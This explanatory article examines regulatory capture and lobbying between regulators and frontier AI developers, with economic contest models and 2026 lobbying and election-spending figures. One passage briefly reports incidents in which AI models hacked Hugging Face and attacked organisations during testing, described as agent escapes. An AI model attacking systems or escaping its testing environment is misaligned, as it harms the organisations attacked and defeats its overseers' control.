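# Regulatory capture and lobbying in repeated dealings between regulators and AI developers

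## Safety concessions, lobbying and capture

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence on policymakers. Economists and political scientists developed the idea largely from the history of American railways, trucking and airlines, and it now comes up often in debates about how governments should oversee artificial intelligence. Only a handful of developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Regulators are the agencies and offices that oversee these developers. Legislators decide what powers the regulators have, a role economists call the political principal.

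Regulators and AI developers bargain over tests, disclosures, audits and release dates, usually more than once. What a developer concedes or wins in one round shapes what everyone expects in the next.

### Who deals with whom, and why they meet again

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests frontier models for the US government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff examine models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the office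 since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. All five companies take part voluntarily, and as of May CAISI had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The White House also deals with the developers directly. In October 2026, President Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. State legislatures write their own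 AI laws, and state attorneys general enforce them.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit responsible for the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Britain instead relies on pledges from developers and on voluntary access for its AI Security Institute. The latest pledges are the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, dates to a meeting that King Charles III hosted two months earlier.

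Each new model brings another round of testing, and both rule changes and elections reopen matters that seemed settled. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some duties under the AI Act and added new prohibitions, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale after the November vote, forecasts more congressional oversight and advises companies to check their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

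Bargaining between regulators and AI developers reopens fastest after safety incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Within weeks the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the framework to the breaches. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, had sent developers its first formal information requests by 24 August. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people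 who said formal proceedings would follow in December or January, but the Commission confirmed only the requests.

Standing oversight is supervision by the same body over many such rounds. An old view is that it weakens over time. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the older the commission supervising the railroads grew, the more it would take the railroads' view of things. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted it. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, because a developer that must face the same regulator next year has a motive to keep its word now.

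### Two kinds of concession and their price

A safety concession is a safety measure that a developer accepts but would not have taken without being asked. If a developer already planned to hire an external auditor, its promise to the White House to hire one is not a concession.

In a relaxation, a regulator or legislature weakens, delays, waives or declines to enforce a rule in a developer's favour. The Omnibus contains a small, clear example. It gave developers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to comply with the duty to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. The Omnibus also delayed duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and August 2028. This delay is better known, but it concerns uses such as recruitment, lending and medical devices, so frontier developers share the benefit with many other firms. Neither delay is by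 itself evidence of impropriety. Legal 500 notes that the Omnibus's preamble attributes the high-risk postponement to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

The price of a concession is what the other side must give up to obtain it, in money, relaxations, effort or political support. The public side gives something up to obtain safety concessions, and developers do the same to obtain relaxations. Sometimes each is the price of the other, as when a regulator drops a rule in return for a voluntary promise. The price of a safety measure differs from what it costs the developer to carry out. An expensive measure may have a low price because the law already requires it and the regulator only has to write a letter.

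An invented example makes the accounting easier to follow. Suppose that a rule obliges a developer to test its models before release. The rule costs the developer $100 million a year and spares the public $300 million of expected harm, meaning the damage from possible accidents and misuse, weighted by how likely each is. A lighter voluntary measure would cost the developer $20 million a year. (All three figures are invented.)

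Now suppose the developer offers the lighter measure on condition that the regulator gives up the rule. The developer saves $80 million a year. The rule was worth $200 million a year to society, because it avoided $300 million of harm and testing cost $100 million. The lighter measure costs $20 million, so it must prevent $220 million of harm to be worth as much. If it prevents less, society is worse off than under the rule, even though the regulator can announce a safety concession. These calculations all depend on the invented figures.

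A safety concession should be one that the public can obtain by giving up little and that the developer would find hard to fake. The White House accord shows how concessions differ in how easily they can be faked. A board committee can meet by 31 January and change nothing, and a company can announce a "process" for internal controls at almost no expense. Giving CAISI's evaluators a model with its safeguards removed is harder to fake, because the evaluators run the tests themselves.

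### Rent and lobbying

The hypothetical $80 million is a rent, a gain that comes from a policy decision rather than from producing something better or cheaper. Calling it a rent doesn't imply that the policy is good or bad. A developer that escapes a rule collects a rent whether the rule is useful or pointless.

Lobbying is the effort and money that a party spends to influence such decisions. Much of it consists of supplying information, some of which regulators badly need. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and insight into what companies are doing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats the same dependence as a danger, because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have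 a stake in the answer. It argues that fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and highly concentrated resources all make a sector prone to capture, and that AI has all three.

### When influence amounts to capture

Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* quotes, covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. It would therefore include a company's useful technical advice, which Wei and colleagues' conditions exclude.

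The CAISI agreements are a plausible case of influence without harm. Developers sign voluntarily, so each has some say over the terms and therefore some influence over public policy. In return, government evaluators examine unreleased models that they would otherwise have no assured access to. Unless someone shows that the government gave up something better to get these agreements, the first condition is not met.

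The Deepwater Horizon oil spill is the most instructive case of harm without industry influence. The rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, and the spill released about 4.9 million barrels. Employees of the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had taken gifts from the industry and had sexual relationships with its staff, and a Wall Street Journal columnist called the agency a rubber stamp for BP. Carrigan argued at a seminar, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), that the misconduct occurred largely in the unit that collected revenue, far from the offices that regulated drilling. He thought it mattered more that Congress, presidents and the public all pressed the agency to promote energy production, while Congress gave its regulatory work little critical attention. In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014)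 concedes that at first glance this looks like the clearest case of capture in recent history.

If Carrigan is right, politics caused the failure and "capture" is the wrong word for it. Many observers disagree. Oil companies may also have helped create the political pressure, which would weaken his argument because they would then have influenced the regulator through the politicians it answered to.

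A possible case in AI comes from 2026, when the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed itself in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request plausibly reduced safety testing. Whether any developer lobbied for it is an open question, and if none did, the government made the mistake on its own.

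The hypothetical testing rule could fall into any of these categories. If the regulator accepts the lighter measure because the developer's engineers have shown that it prevents nearly all the same harm, the developer has influenced the regulator and the public gains. If the regulator gives up the rule because it cannot find testers to hire, the public loses, but the developer had no part in the decision. The outcome is capture only if the developer's pressure causes a swap that falls short of the break-even point.

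Proving capture in a real decision is laborious. Carpenter and Moss ask for an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a policy shift away from that interest and towards the industry's, and industry action effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift. They also require intent, which they admit will make them miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think observers far more often find capture where there is none. In AI, the account of the public interest is itself in dispute, as the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation.

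In May 2026 the press reported that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, but the testing framework that the White House finalised in August was voluntary. The order of events does not establish that developers persuaded the White House against a mandatory review, or that such a review would have served the public better, although it looks suspicious.

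Capture can make rules weaker or stricter. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. In the older theory, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules that keep rivals out. The invented testing rule could serve that purpose, since the largest developers may be able to afford $100 million a year that would ruin a newcomer. But an established firm's acceptance of a rule is weak evidence of capture. When large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a US workplace rule on cotton dust, the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could explain the rule's survival equally well.

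Industries today probably press for less regulation considerably more often than for more, as Moss and Carpenter judge in the conclusion to the same book. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. It also warns that groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies, could also sway a central AI regulator.

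Capture also comes in degrees. A testing rule that developers have diluted may still leave the public better off than no rule would. Carpenter and Moss call this "weak capture". They use "strong capture" for regulation so distorted that the public would be better off with none, or with a complete replacement.

### Patience

How two parties treat each other over many rounds depends on how much they value future benefits. A party's patience, which economists also call the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one unit of benefit in the next round is worth to it now. At a patience of 0.9, a benefit of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now.

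Turnover also lowers effective patience, which is patience multiplied by the chance of still being in the relationship next round. An official with a patience of 0.9 and an even chance of keeping the job has an effective patience of 0.45. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the directorship of CAISI four days after he took it up.

Someone assessing a real bargain can start with the simplest model, a contest in which everyone spends on lobbying for the same favour, and compare it with what AI companies actually spend. The next steps are to consider a single deal, then repeated deals between more or less patient parties, and then collusion, in which a regulator secretly favours a developer at the political principal's expense and receives a reward for it. The assessor has to look separately for capture that involves no payment. The assessor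 can then turn to the record in the American states, Brussels and Washington, and ask where the models' assumptions fail for AI.

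## Estimating how much a lobbying contest will consume

In a lobbying contest, every party spends money to win a policy prize, and the losers do not get their money back. Economists call the contestants' total spending, as a share of the prize's value, "rent dissipation". They can seldom measure it directly, because data are scarce and people often deny that anyone was seeking a rent at all, as the working paper *Rent Seeking* notes. Economists therefore use models of contests to estimate it.

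The earliest proposal, made by Gordon Tullock in 1967, Anne Krueger in 1974 and Richard Posner in 1975, was that competition for a rent uses up 100% of it, as Hinnosaar (2018) recounts in *Optimal sequential contests*. One of Krueger's cases was India, where the government gave out import licences in proportion to factories' capacity. A firm could get more licences by building plant it did not need, and it had a reason to keep building until the cost matched the licences' value. If every contest worked like this, anyone who knew what a rule cost the developers would also know what they would spend fighting it.

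### Tullock's contest

Tullock later built a model in which the contestants together spend less than the prize is worth. Suppose the regulator will exempt one developer from the invented testing rule for a year, which would save the winner $100 million. (The dollar figures in this and the following examples are also invented.) In the version Tullock published in 1980, a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. A developer that spends $20 million of an $80 million total has a one-in-four chance.

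Each developer keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Let V be the prize, x one developer's spending and X the total. The developer's expected profit is V·x/X − x, which is highest when

V(X − x)/X² = 1.

With n identical developers, X equals nx. Each therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and all of them together spend V(n − 1)/n.

Two developers competing for a $100 million prize spend $25 million each, or $50 million in total. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a profit of $25 million. Five developers competing for the same prize spend $16 million each, or $80 million in total, and each expects a profit of $4 million. The early claim that lobbying consumes the whole prize is therefore nearly right when there are many contestants, but only a handful of companies build frontier models.

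Total spending also depends on how strongly money affects the decision. A more general version of the model raises each party's spending to a power before working out the shares. A developer that outspends its only rival two to one wins two times in three with a power of 1, and four times in five with a power of 2. A lemma in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that n equal rivals together spend a share of the prize equal to the power times (n − 1)/n, up to 100%. In the invented example, two developers would spend $75 million at a power of 1.5 and the full $100 million at a power of 2. Nobody can look up the power for a real regulator, so the estimate for two equal rivals should be a range, with $50 million near the bottom if the power is at least 1.

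### When one side has much less at stake

The two sides in a dispute over a safety rule rarely value winning equally. Suppose one developer wants the regulator to suspend the hypothetical rule for a year, and safety groups want to keep it. The developer values the suspension at $100 million. The safety groups value preventing it at $10 million, which is the most they would pay to be sure of winning.

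Call the two stakes V₁ and V₂. Each side again spends until its last dollar brings back a dollar, so V₁x₂/X² = 1 for the developer and V₂x₁/X² = 1 for the opponents. Dividing one condition by the other shows that the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Total spending is then

X = V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂).

If the developer has $100 million at stake and its opponents have $10 million, the two sides spend about $9.1 million in total. The developer spends $8.3 million, the opponents spend $0.8 million, and the developer wins 10 times in 11.

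Low spending can be a sign of weak opposition rather than a small prize. Someone who saw only the $9.1 million and assumed two equal rivals would double it and infer a prize of about $18 million, when the true figure is $100 million. Against weak opponents, the size of the prize hardly affects the spending. If the rule cost the developer $1 billion, the total would rise only to $9.9 million, and it would never exceed the opponents' stake of $10 million, however large the prize. If the opponents' stake rose to $100 million instead, the total would jump to $50 million.

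Lobbying spending is also a poor measure of the harm. In the invented example, society loses a net $200 million each year without the rule. Since the developer wins 10 times in 11, the expected loss is about $182 million, 20 times what the two sides spend. The opponents' stake is far smaller than the public's because most of the people the rule protects leave the lobbying to others. Che and Gale (1998) note in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that free riding within diffuse groups, such as consumers, can hide how much their members value the prize.

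Developers can free ride as well, because most relaxations benefit the whole industry. Suppose that dropping the rule saves each of five developers $100 million. Each one considers only its own gain when deciding whether to spend another dollar, so in Tullock's model the five together spend no more than one would have spent alone. If a trade association made them act as one party with a stake of $500 million, total spending by both sides would rise only from $9.1 million to $9.8 million against opponents with a stake of $10 million, but from $50 million to $83 million against opponents with a stake of $100 million.

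### When the highest spender always wins

In Tullock's model, the party that spends less can still win. Che and Gale analyse lobbying as an "all-pay auction", in which the party that spends most always wins and the losers still pay. Two parties with equal stakes then spend, on average, a combined amount equal to the whole prize. If the stakes are V₁ and V₂, with V₁ larger, expected total spending is V₂(V₁ + V₂)/(2V₁). For the invented stakes of $100 million and $10 million, that is $5.5 million, even less than in Tullock's contest.

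The opponents will never spend more than $10 million, so the developer can guarantee a win by spending that much. This discourages the opponents, who spend nothing 90% of the time. Both sides choose their spending at random within limits, because if either settled on a fixed sum, the other would outspend it by a dollar. On average, the developer spends $5 million and the opponents spend $500,000, and the developer wins 95% of the time.

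Making money more decisive therefore raises spending when the two sides have similar stakes and lowers it when their stakes are far apart. Comparing the two formulas shows that the all-pay auction consumes more than Tullock's contest only if the weaker side's stake is above roughly 41% of the stronger side's.

In 1993 the economists Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries used the all-pay auction to argue that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most. Suppose that three developers value a single exemption at $100 million, $10 million and $9 million. Only the two with the highest stakes spend anything, and expected spending is $5.5 million. If the politician excludes the first developer, the other two are nearly equal, so neither gives up and expected spending rises to $8.55 million. This result holds only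 if the politician must then give the prize to the highest spender. If lobbying records show spending rising after the largest developer drops out, the prize may be no bigger than before.

### Caps on lobbying

Che and Gale show that capping what each party may spend can increase total lobbying spending. In the invented all-pay contest, a cap of $4 million stops the developer from outbidding its opponents. The opponents now have a real chance of winning, so both sides spend up to the cap, and the total rises from an average of $5.5 million to $8 million. Any cap between $2.75 million and $5 million raises the total to twice the cap. A lower cap reduces spending, and a higher one leaves it unchanged on average.

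Che and Gale count this as a loss if the party that values the prize most is also the one whose victory would most benefit society, because under the cap the two sides win equally often. They add that the cap may do good if one side represents a diffuse group whose stake looks smaller than it is, as the safety groups do in the example. There, the $4 million cap cuts the developer's chance of winning from 95% to 50%. It adds $2.5 million in lobbying but lowers society's expected loss from $190 million to $100 million, so minimising total spending would be the wrong goal.

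A cap on lobbying can raise spending only if nobody can get around it. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, let lobbyists exceed the cap at a higher cost, for example by paying penalties or spending less efficiently, and found that such a cap doesn't raise spending. Che and Gale's reply (2006) describes this result as showing that such a cap has no effect at all. According to *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), if the politician already favours one side, a cap always helps that side, and tightening a binding cap always reduces expected contributions.

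On the other hand, *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reaches Che and Gale's conclusion for a different reason. In its model, each lobby bargains with the politician, and a mild cap improves the lobby's bargaining position. Lobbying becomes more worthwhile, so more lobbies form, and total contributions can rise. The paper also presents evidence from US states that fits this prediction. Che and Gale mention that real spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions, but they do not treat that as proof because much else changed in those years.

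Kaplan and Wettstein's assumption is probably more realistic for AI rules. A developer that reaches a limit on contributions can still pay for advertising, opinion polls or research. Some of that money is lost to society, whereas a contribution goes to somebody who can use it. The models add up everything the contestants spend, which may be more than society loses.

### When rivals see each other's spending

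So far, each party has chosen its spending without seeing what the others spent. In practice, disclosure laws and public campaigns reveal a good deal about spending. Hinnosaar solved Tullock's contest for parties that move in sequence, each seeing the total spent before it.

With two equal parties, the order of moves makes no difference, and they still spend half the prize. With three, moving one after another raises total spending. The last party responds to what the first two have spent, the second anticipates that response, and the first anticipates both. If X is now the share of the prize that the three spend in total, these conditions reduce to 6X² − 6X + 1 = 0. The relevant solution is about 0.79, compared with 0.67 when all three move at the same time.

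In the invented $100 million contest, the first developer spends about $36 million, the second $26 million and the third $17 million. The first spends so much to discourage the other two. They cut back, but by less than the first adds, so total spending rises. The first developer's expected profit is about $9.6 million, higher than its followers' but lower than the $11.1 million that each of the three would expect if nobody could see the others' spending.

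The gap widens quickly as more parties join. Five parties moving in sequence spend 95.87% of the prize, and Hinnosaar calculates that it would take 24 parties moving at once to spend as much. A few contestants can therefore come close to the full dissipation of the early claim if they move in turn and watch each other.

Hinnosaar concludes that total spending is lowest when the parties cannot see what the others spend. This counts against lobbying disclosure, which the United States requires every quarter. But his model assumes identical parties that each spend only once. Real lobbyists file reports and then spend again, which weakens the first mover's commitment. Disclosure also helps outsiders detect capture, a benefit the model leaves out.

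### Contests over several rounds

Many policy decisions take several steps. A relaxation of the rules may need to get through a committee, a full vote and then a court challenge. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two parties that fight a series of such battles for one final prize.

A best-of-three contest shows the main effect. Suppose that the hypothetical $100 million relaxation goes to whichever side first wins two votes, that both sides value it equally, and that each vote is a Tullock contest. If the sides are level after two votes, they spend a total of $50 million on the third, and each expects a profit of $25 million. Winning the second vote is therefore worth $75 million to the side that won the first, because it would get $100 million immediately instead of facing a deciding vote worth $25 million. The other side would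 gain only $25 million from winning, since it would still have to compete in the deciding vote. As a result, the two sides spend a total of $18.75 million on the second vote, and the leader has a 75% chance of winning it.

Working back to the first vote shows that the two sides together spend about $33 million on it. Their expected spending over the whole series is $64 million, which is more than the $50 million they would spend on a single vote but well short of the prize. Spending drops after the first vote because the side that has fallen behind has little reason to keep fighting, so the leader can spend less too. Economists call this the "discouragement effect".

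Deng and colleagues prove that even a very long series of contests need not consume the whole prize. In a tug-of-war, where a side must get a certain number of wins ahead to take the prize, total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however large the required lead. They trace this to exchangeability, which means that only the number of wins matters, not their order. An early win therefore keeps its value throughout the contest, so the leader can build up an advantage until the other side gives up, long before the contest is formally over.

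The result changes if leads are fragile. If a party has to win many rounds in a row, one defeat wipes out its whole lead, and spending comes close to the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues show that this almost full dissipation occurs exactly when a contest has "transient dominance", meaning that each side, including the eventual winner, almost certainly has next to no prospects at some point before the end. A tug-of-war has this property if the lead needed to win is large enough and there is some chance after each battle that the contest returns to its starting position.

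Their "iterated incumbency contest" is the model closest to AI regulation. One side starts as the incumbent. In each round, an outside shock may reopen the contest, and the challenger can then take over by winning several battles before the incumbent wins one. The side in charge after the last round gets the prize. If the incumbent's advantage is strong and there are enough rounds, the two sides together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. Deng and colleagues have technology markets and evolution in mind, but elections and safety incidents could be similar shocks in AI regulation.

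### Truces between rivals

Rivals who meet year after year can also agree, openly or tacitly, to stop spending. This may make repeated contests over regulation less wasteful than single ones, a comparison that Shaffer and Shogren (2008) examine in *Infinitely repeated contests*.

If two equal developers compete every year for the invented exemption and fight each time, each expects a profit of $25 million a year. If both spend nothing, chance decides the winner and each expects $50 million a year. But one of them could cheat by spending a single dollar. It would then account for all the spending, so it would win for certain and gain almost $100 million that year. If the rival responded by fighting in every later year, the cheat would expect $25 million a year from then on.

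Let δ be the developers' patience. Keeping the truce is worth 50/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 100 + 25δ/(1 − δ). The truce holds if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. This is the two-party case, without noise, of a condition in Boudreau and Shunda (2015), *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*. For n equal rivals it becomes n/(n + 1), so five developers would need a patience of at least 5/6. A party that may not survive until next year needs more. An advocacy group with a patience of 0.9 and a 70% chance of renewed funding has an effective patience of 0.63, too low for even a two-party truce.

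Boudreau and Shunda then add noise by treating each side as if it had already spent a little before the contest began. A side that breaks a truce can no longer be certain of winning the prize with a single dollar, so cheating costs more and truces become easier to sustain. If each side starts with the equivalent of $5 million, the patience that two equal rivals need falls from 0.67 to 0.43. Doubling the prize raises it to 0.51. According to Boudreau and Shunda, Shaffer and Shogren find that noise makes truces harder to sustain. Shaffer and Shogren model noise as a lower power in Tullock's formula, which makes fighting cheaper and so a weaker punishment for cheating. With a power of one half, two equal rivals need a patience of 0.8. The effect of noise on a truce therefore depends on whether it mainly reduces the gain from cheating or the cost of fighting.

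A truce between very unequal parties has to divide the prize unequally. In the contest between the developer and the safety groups, the developer expects a profit of about $83 million a year from fighting, so it would refuse a truce that gave it the relaxation only half the time. If a lottery instead gave it the relaxation nine years in ten, both sides would do better than by fighting. The developer would keep to this truce if its patience were at least 0.58, but the safety groups would need a patience of about 0.91, because they win so rarely that a year of certain victory is very tempting.

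All these truces rest on the assumption that one year's result doesn't affect the next year's contest. If winning this year makes it easier to win next year, patience can make a truce harder to keep, because a patient party has more to gain from breaking it first.

### Which contest fits a rule reopened every year

If the regulator decides each year whether the testing rule applies for that year only, and last year's result gives nobody an advantage, the lobbying is a series of separate Tullock contests, each with a prize of $100 million. Two equal rivals together spend $50 million a year unless they reach a truce. Tullock's model is a safer starting point than an all-pay auction, which would fit only if the regulator always sided with the bigger spender, because regulators also respond to evidence, courts and public opinion.

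Few AI rules follow such a regular schedule. A relaxation usually stands until an election, a new model or an incident reopens it, which is closer to the incumbency contest of Deng and colleagues. But the prize in their model comes only after the last round, whereas a developer saves money in every year without the rule, so their finding of almost full dissipation may not carry over. A rougher method is to use the relaxation's value until the next reopening as the prize in Tullock's formula. With a patience of 0.9 and an even chance each year that the relaxation survives, each further year counts for 0.45 of the one before. The prize is then about $182 million, and two equal rivals together spend $91 million at each reopening. If the relaxation is permanent, the prize is $1 billion and they spend $500 million at once.

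The pattern of spending over the years can show that an assessor has picked the wrong contest.

| Type of contest | When it fits | What the spending would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yearly Tullock contests | Each decision covers one year, and luck plays a part | Both sides spend steadily, in proportion to their stakes, whoever won last year |
| All-pay auction | The highest spender always wins | A much weaker side spends nothing in most years and a lot in a few |
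| Series of battles with a lasting lead | A side needs several wins, and early wins keep counting | Spending starts high and falls on both sides once one pulls ahead |
| Incumbency contest | The outcome stands until a shock reopens it | Spending jumps after elections or incidents, and the losing side comes back |
| Truce | The same patient rivals meet every year | Neither side spends much for years, until one breaks the truce and both start fighting |

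An assessor who treats a permanent repeal as a one-year contest will expect equal rivals to spend $50 million a year in the invented example. The rivals will instead spend $500 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. At a patience of 0.9, $50 million every year forever is also worth $500 million today, so the assessor is wrong about the timing but not the total. Someone who checks only a single year's lobbying figures would miss this error.

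Weak opposition and a truce are harder to tell apart because total spending is low in both, so the assessor has to compare how much each side spends and how often it wins. Against weak opponents, the developer in the example spends ten times as much as they do and wins ten contests in eleven. In a truce between equals, neither side spends anything and each wins about half the time.

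## Comparing the estimate with what AI companies spend

In the invented example, two equal rivals spend $50 million a year fighting over one testing rule. Anthropic and OpenAI together reported about $9.4 million of federal lobbying on all issues, from export controls to copyright, in the first nine months of 2026. Including election spending makes the total much larger, but it still looks small compared with what AI policy may be worth to these companies.

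### What the lobbying reports count

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. For July to September 2026, the latest quarter with published figures, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, reported $2.15 million. Each amount was the most that company had reported for a single quarter.

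Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 from July to September of that year, according to Axios (2023). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent just under $3 million in 2025, according to Particle News' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. It spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, almost double the same period a year earlier, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, lists $7.1 million for Meta and $4.1 million for Google's parent company from January to March, though both also lobby on matters such as privacy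 and competition.

Totals for several companies are less reliable. The three reports for July to September add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because companies can choose how to define lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, which also includes lobbying state governments and appealing to the public but covers contacts with fewer federal officials. Nvidia's figure could therefore be too high or too low for a fair comparison with the other two.

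That doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the companies' own figures. POGO's total for 2026 so far is also roughly 30% above what the companies reported, so POGO is probably counting something extra, perhaps the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which the companies' totals already include.

Press summaries can also be wrong. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending for the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million. But the quarterly figures in Axios (2025) add up to $1.18 million, and only that total is consistent with spending almost doubling by 2026.

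The federal reports leave out lobbying of state legislatures, which states record under 50 different sets of rules. Trade associations file their own reports, which do not show whose money paid for which campaign. Companies must count the time staff spend preparing for contacts with officials, but not policy work done for other purposes or most research grants. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the broadest available figure, almost $130 million in lobbyists' income from AI-related work in 2025. This figure is too broad to measure what developers spend, because more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of that year, some of them against the developers.

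### Election money on opposing sides

Developers, their executives and their investors also pay for election advertising, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter oversight. Meta had its own committees, which were most active in states considering AI laws or limits on data centres.

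NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the two networks' spending and results. The figures for Meta come from a New York Times report relayed in The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Meta |
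| Money | At least $54 million spent | Over $63 million spent, by its own count | $65 million pledged, of which $25 million went back to Meta |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 | Not reported |

Federal filings show a lower total. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Spending on state elections probably explains part of the difference. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

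Anthropic's role is hard to measure. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's contribution on elections. The restriction may have little effect, since the nonprofit can use that contribution for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

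The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Together, they spent about $23 million on the race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

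These two sums largely funded opposing sides, with Anthropic on one and OpenAI's president and investors on the other, so adding them together would give a misleading measure of the industry's pressure on regulators. But Public First does not simply represent the public. Citation Needed, White's tracker of political spending, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business. If they are right, Stigler's theory of capture applies to Anthropic.

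The total can change several times over depending on whose money is counted. Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, spent more than $445 million on the midterms, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. He has many other business and political interests, so nobody can say how much of that money, if any, he spent to influence AI policy.

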